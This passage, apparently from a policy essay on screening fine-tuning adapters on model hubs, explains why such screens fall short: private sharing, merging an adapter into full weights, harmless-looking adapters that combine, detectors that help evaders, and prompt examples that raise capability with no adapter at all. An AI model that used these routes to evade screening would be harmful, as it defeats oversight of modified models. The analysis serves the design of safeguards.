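A hub can screen only what people upload to it. Someone can email an adapter, post it on a site that doesn't screen, or keep it on a company's servers and sell access to the adapted model. Anyone with suitable recordings and a graphics processor can train an adapter at home and never share it. A criminal law can cover possession of a private file, as the UK offence does, but the police still have to find the file.

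People who receive files privately could run the detector themselves, since some weights-only methods need only an ordinary processor. But distributing the detector would also help publishers who want to evade it.

A screen designed for adapters would miss some uploads. A publisher can add BA to the base model's weights and upload the result as a complete model, though a hub that knows the base model can recover the update by subtraction. Users can also attach several adapters at once, and two that each look harmless may have a different effect together. A hub with 100,000 adapters would have about five billion pairs to test.

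A model can also become a better agent without any change to its weights. Putting three expert games in the prompt gave the household-game model most of the adapter's gain. Anyone can paste such games into a prompt, and there would be no adapter for a detector to check.
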